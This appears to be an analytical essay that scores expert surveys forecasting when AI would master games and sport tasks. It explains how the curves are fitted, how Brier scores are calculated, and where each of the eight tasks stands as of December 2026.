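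Only 21% of the people invited in 2016 replied, and 15% in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions in 2023 by describing the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress and paying participants $50. The respondents know machine learning, but most probably don't specialise in games, and the organisers didn't select them for forecasting skill.

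Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, so they don't have to guess whether anyone will want to work on StarCraft. But a task can become feasible without anyone noticing, which makes the forecasts hard to check.

Zhang and colleagues asked when each task would be achieved and made public, rather than when it would become feasible. AI can't achieve a task before it is feasible, so the same beliefs should produce later dates under this wording. The 2019 forecasts were still earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys, so researchers had become more optimistic about those tasks.

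### Turning three answers into a date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, they give the number of years until a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

The two versions of the question often produce different curves, though they should produce the same one. When asked about an AI composing a top-forty song, in an example Levermore gives, people asked for a year said there was an even chance within 10 years, while people asked for a probability gave only a 27.5% chance within 10 years. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that the fixed-years version, which asks for a probability, produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same for three. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts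 gives them equal weight.

The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. This curve starts at 0% and rises towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and a larger scale stretches it over more years. When the shape is 3, the probability that the task is feasible after t years is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t / scale.

For the 5 km race, the median answers in 2016 were a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 3.74 matches the ten-year answer. At ten years, x = 10/3.74 = 2.67, so P = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2) = 1 − 0.069 × 7.25, or 50%. The curve is too high at five years, where it gives about 15%. AI Impacts uses least squares, which picks the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps at the three points. This gives a shape of about 3.7 and a scale of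 about 3.0.

| Years | Answer | Shape 3, scale 3.74 | Shape 3.7, scale 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 92% |

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the belief that a task may never be possible. In 2023 the analysts replaced answers of "never" with 100 million years.

Finally, the analysts average the curves. If one respondent's curve is at 90% after ten years and another's is at 20%, the average is 55%. The published date is the year when the average of all the curves reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues combined the curves differently, by taking the median shape and the median scale. This changed the dates considerably, even for answers from the same 2016 survey:

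| Method | Even odds for all Atari games | Even odds for the World Series of Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the fixed-probabilities answers | Mid-2026 | Mid-2019 |
| Average of all the curves | Early 2025 | Early 2020 |
| Median shape and scale | Late 2033 | Mid-2021 |

The poker program Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019. The same survey's forecast for poker was either exactly right or two years too late, depending on the method.

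### The 2016 forecasts for games and sport

The first three columns of figures below are median answers to the fixed-probabilities question, as Levermore lists them. The fourth comes from Grace and colleagues' averaged curves, which use both versions of the question. All figures are in years from mid-2016.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50%, averaged curves | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 37 |
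| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 39 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 42 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8.8 | 38 |
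| Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12.4 | 44 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 5 | 10 | 20 | 11.8 | 28 |

The samples are small. If about half of the 24 people who considered StarCraft got the fixed-probabilities version, the five-year median for that version comes from around a dozen answers. The round numbers also suggest that respondents guessed quickly. The median answers for all Atari games and for a random computer game were identical, though the second task covers far more kinds of game.

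AI Impacts asked about all eight tasks again in 2022 and 2023. Among people who had to name a year, the only statistically significant change was for the 5 km race, which moved about 3.5 years closer, according to Grace and colleagues. With eight tasks, a change that clear would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Both surveys included poker, although Pluribus had already won at it. The typical number of years respondents gave for AI to have an even chance of mastering poker fell by about one between the two surveys, so in 2022 they must still have thought it was at least a year away. Many of them were probably answering about games they did not follow.

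### How the forecasts scored by 2023

Zhang and colleagues judged that AI had achieved two of the tasks in the 2016 survey by January 2022, poker and all Atari games. The survey's forecasts implied 3.92. They described the difference as not statistically significant, since their 95% interval ran from one to seven. With so few tasks, almost any plausible count would have fallen within that interval.

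The 2019 respondents expected AI to achieve 1.65 of their tasks by the same date, and it achieved one, Atari. They had given this a 50% chance of happening by 2024, but DeepMind announced its Atari system, Agent57, only five or six months after they answered.

Levermore scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks in February 2023 with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while 50% scores 0.25 either way.

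Levermore required a public achievement and allowed labs a year to produce one after the task became feasible, so he used forecasts for the first 5.5 years instead of the full 6.5. He also rounded down, so the 5 km forecast of 10% after 5 years and 50% after 10 counted as 10%, though the gamma curve gives about 15% at 5.5 years.

Respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to happen by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. The Brier score was 0.21. He also tested what would have happened if every forecast had been earlier or later:

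| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The shuffled dates did worst, which suggests that researchers knew something about which tasks would come first as well as the overall pace. But Levermore shuffled the dates only once.

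He concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Seven tasks had passed the date by which forecasters gave them a 50% chance of being achieved, but not the date for a 90% chance. Of these, AI had managed to group unfamiliar images, sort long lists and answer factual questions, but had not mastered StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes of practice, or folding laundry.

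Forecasts for the eight game and sport tasks scored better than the rest. Under Levermore's method, their Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the other 24 tasks, which is no better than always answering 50%. Respondents did well on games because they gave four tasks that Levermore judged unmet only a 10% chance each. They were still too optimistic, since their probabilities for the eight tasks add up to 2.8 and only the poker task was met.

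Neither result is firm. If the eight probabilities were exactly right and the tasks were independent, there would still be about an 11% chance of one success or none. But the tasks aren't independent. If laboratories lose interest in games, several tasks fail together, so these eight provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones would. The disagreement over Agent57 matters even more here than for the full list, because counting the all-Atari-games task as met would double the score for games from 0.10 to 0.20.

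### The eight tasks in December 2026

The next table separates public demonstrations from what a leading laboratory could probably do within a year. The last column is a judgment, and the doubtful cases follow the table.

| Task | Even odds by | Shown in public? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes, against professionals in 2019, though not in the tournament | Yes |
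| Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by February 2023 | Probably |
| StarCraft II | 2021 | No, AlphaStar stayed below the best players | Probably |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 2021 | Not by February 2023 | Probably |
| Go with human-like practice | Late 2024 | Not by February 2023 | Doubtful |
| All Atari games | 2026 | Disputed, since Agent57 played 57 games | Yes |
| Random computer game | 2026 | Partly, in unfamiliar games without time pressure | Doubtful |
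| 5 km race | 2026 | Nearly, at a faster pace over a half marathon | Yes |

The 5 km race is the clearest success since 2023, unless a judge requires a separate 5 km race. The survey asked when the task would be feasible, so it arguably counts as achieved sometime in the year before the half marathon. That is nine to ten years after the survey, close to the median forecast of ten years.

AI has repeatedly fallen short of expectations at Angry Birds. Survey respondents in 2019 expected it to master the game sooner than any other task, as did those in 2016 when their answers are combined the same way. But the date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of success slipped from mid-2020 to late 2022. The game should suit a computer, since there is time to plan each shot and a program can simulate where the blocks will fall. The most likely obstacle is that a large laboratory would get little credit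 for beating people at it.

StarCraft is harder to judge because the program is allowed to see only a video of the screen. A lab willing to spend what DeepMind spent on AlphaStar could probably train a small, fast network to play this way.

In 2021, EfficientZero matched professional testers on a typical Atari game after two hours of play. The survey allows only 20 minutes, but the opponent is much weaker and the AI has to succeed on only half the games. The survey's ban on game-specific knowledge may rule out language models, which were probably trained on guides to many Atari games.

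Mastering Go with human-like practice needs a much larger improvement. The survey's example was AlphaGo, which had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A program would have to learn from 2,000 times fewer games. But the wording limits only the number of games, so a system that had also read every available Go book might qualify.

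The random computer game is doubtful for a different reason. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people needed, but those games are small and wait for the player. Ten minutes of game time is plenty for a slow model if the game pauses between moves, but a random choice could just as easily be a fast 3D shooter, where ten minutes is very little.

These verdicts matter a great deal to the score. By December 2026, 10.5 years after the survey, the first four tasks had passed their 90% dates. The other four had passed only their 50% dates, so with Levermore's rounding each scores 0.25 whatever happened. A judge who finds no public success at Angry Birds, StarCraft or 20-minute Atari would calculate

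(0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.43,

which is terrible. A judge who considers all three feasible would calculate

(4 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.13,

which is very good. Researchers either badly misjudged games or forecast them well, depending on three tasks that laboratories have had little reason to attempt.

Rounding can also distort the scores. If Levermore repeated his exercise now with the same one-year allowance, he would use forecasts for 9.5 years. Rounding would treat the forecast for the 5 km race as 10% and give it a score of 0.81, although the race happened almost exactly on the median date. The gamma curve gives about 45% at 9.5 years and a much fairer score of 0.30. The curves would therefore be better for updating the scoring.

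### A 27-year wait for mathematics

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least even odds of achieving each of the eight game and sport tasks within ten years, but thought it would take 27 years to reach even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came less than three years after the survey. The survey required the system to work "without more input from humans", so under a strict reading, whether the solution counts depends on how much guidance OpenAI's system received.

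One early success doesn't prove that the mathematics forecast was unreasonable. If the chance were the same every year, even odds within 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within the first three. But a forecaster who gives 7% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.86 for it, so this one task would worsen an overall score more than several of the game tasks combined.

Experts still disagreed widely two years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Those forecasts score 0.04 and 0.49. Averaging all the experts' forecasts would hide how accurate some of them were.

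### Prediction platforms

Forecasters on a platform such as Metaculus choose which questions to answer and can change their forecasts until a question closes. Survey respondents answer once, often about a subject they have hardly considered. A platform's score therefore depends on when it counts the forecasts. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for nine months and 95% for the last three, and it happens at the end of the year. The final forecast scores 0.0025, but the average over the year is

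0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.48.

Only the forecasts made at the start can be compared fairly with a survey from the same date.

Comparing scores fairly also requires equally difficult questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of p should expect a score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. For the eight game and sport tasks in the 2016 survey, the expected score in 2023 was 0.15 and the actual score was 0.10. Miles Brundage's eight game forecasts for 2017 had an expected score of 0.20 and an actual score of 0.18. The survey's lower score is better, but much of the difference arises because more of its questions were about events it considered unlikely. Both beat their expected scores by margins small enough to be luck.

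Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI includes the game Montezuma's Revenge as one of four tests, but it can't be used to score forecasts about the game separately. The question resolves only when one system passes all four, so the resolution date depends on which test takes longest to pass and on whether anyone tries all of them with one system.

Recent evaluations of group forecasts cover AI progress more broadly than games and sports. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, written by the organisers of a yearly forecasting exercise, reported that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Benchmarks resemble games in having fixed rules and a score, but laboratories have stronger commercial reasons to keep improving on benchmarks.

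In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

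Levermore found that progress in games up to 2023 was slower than researchers expected, the opposite of Todd's result. Both findings can be right, because laboratories moved their money from games to language models during those years. A forecaster who corrects for Todd's result by making every predicted date earlier could therefore make a forecast about StarCraft worse.
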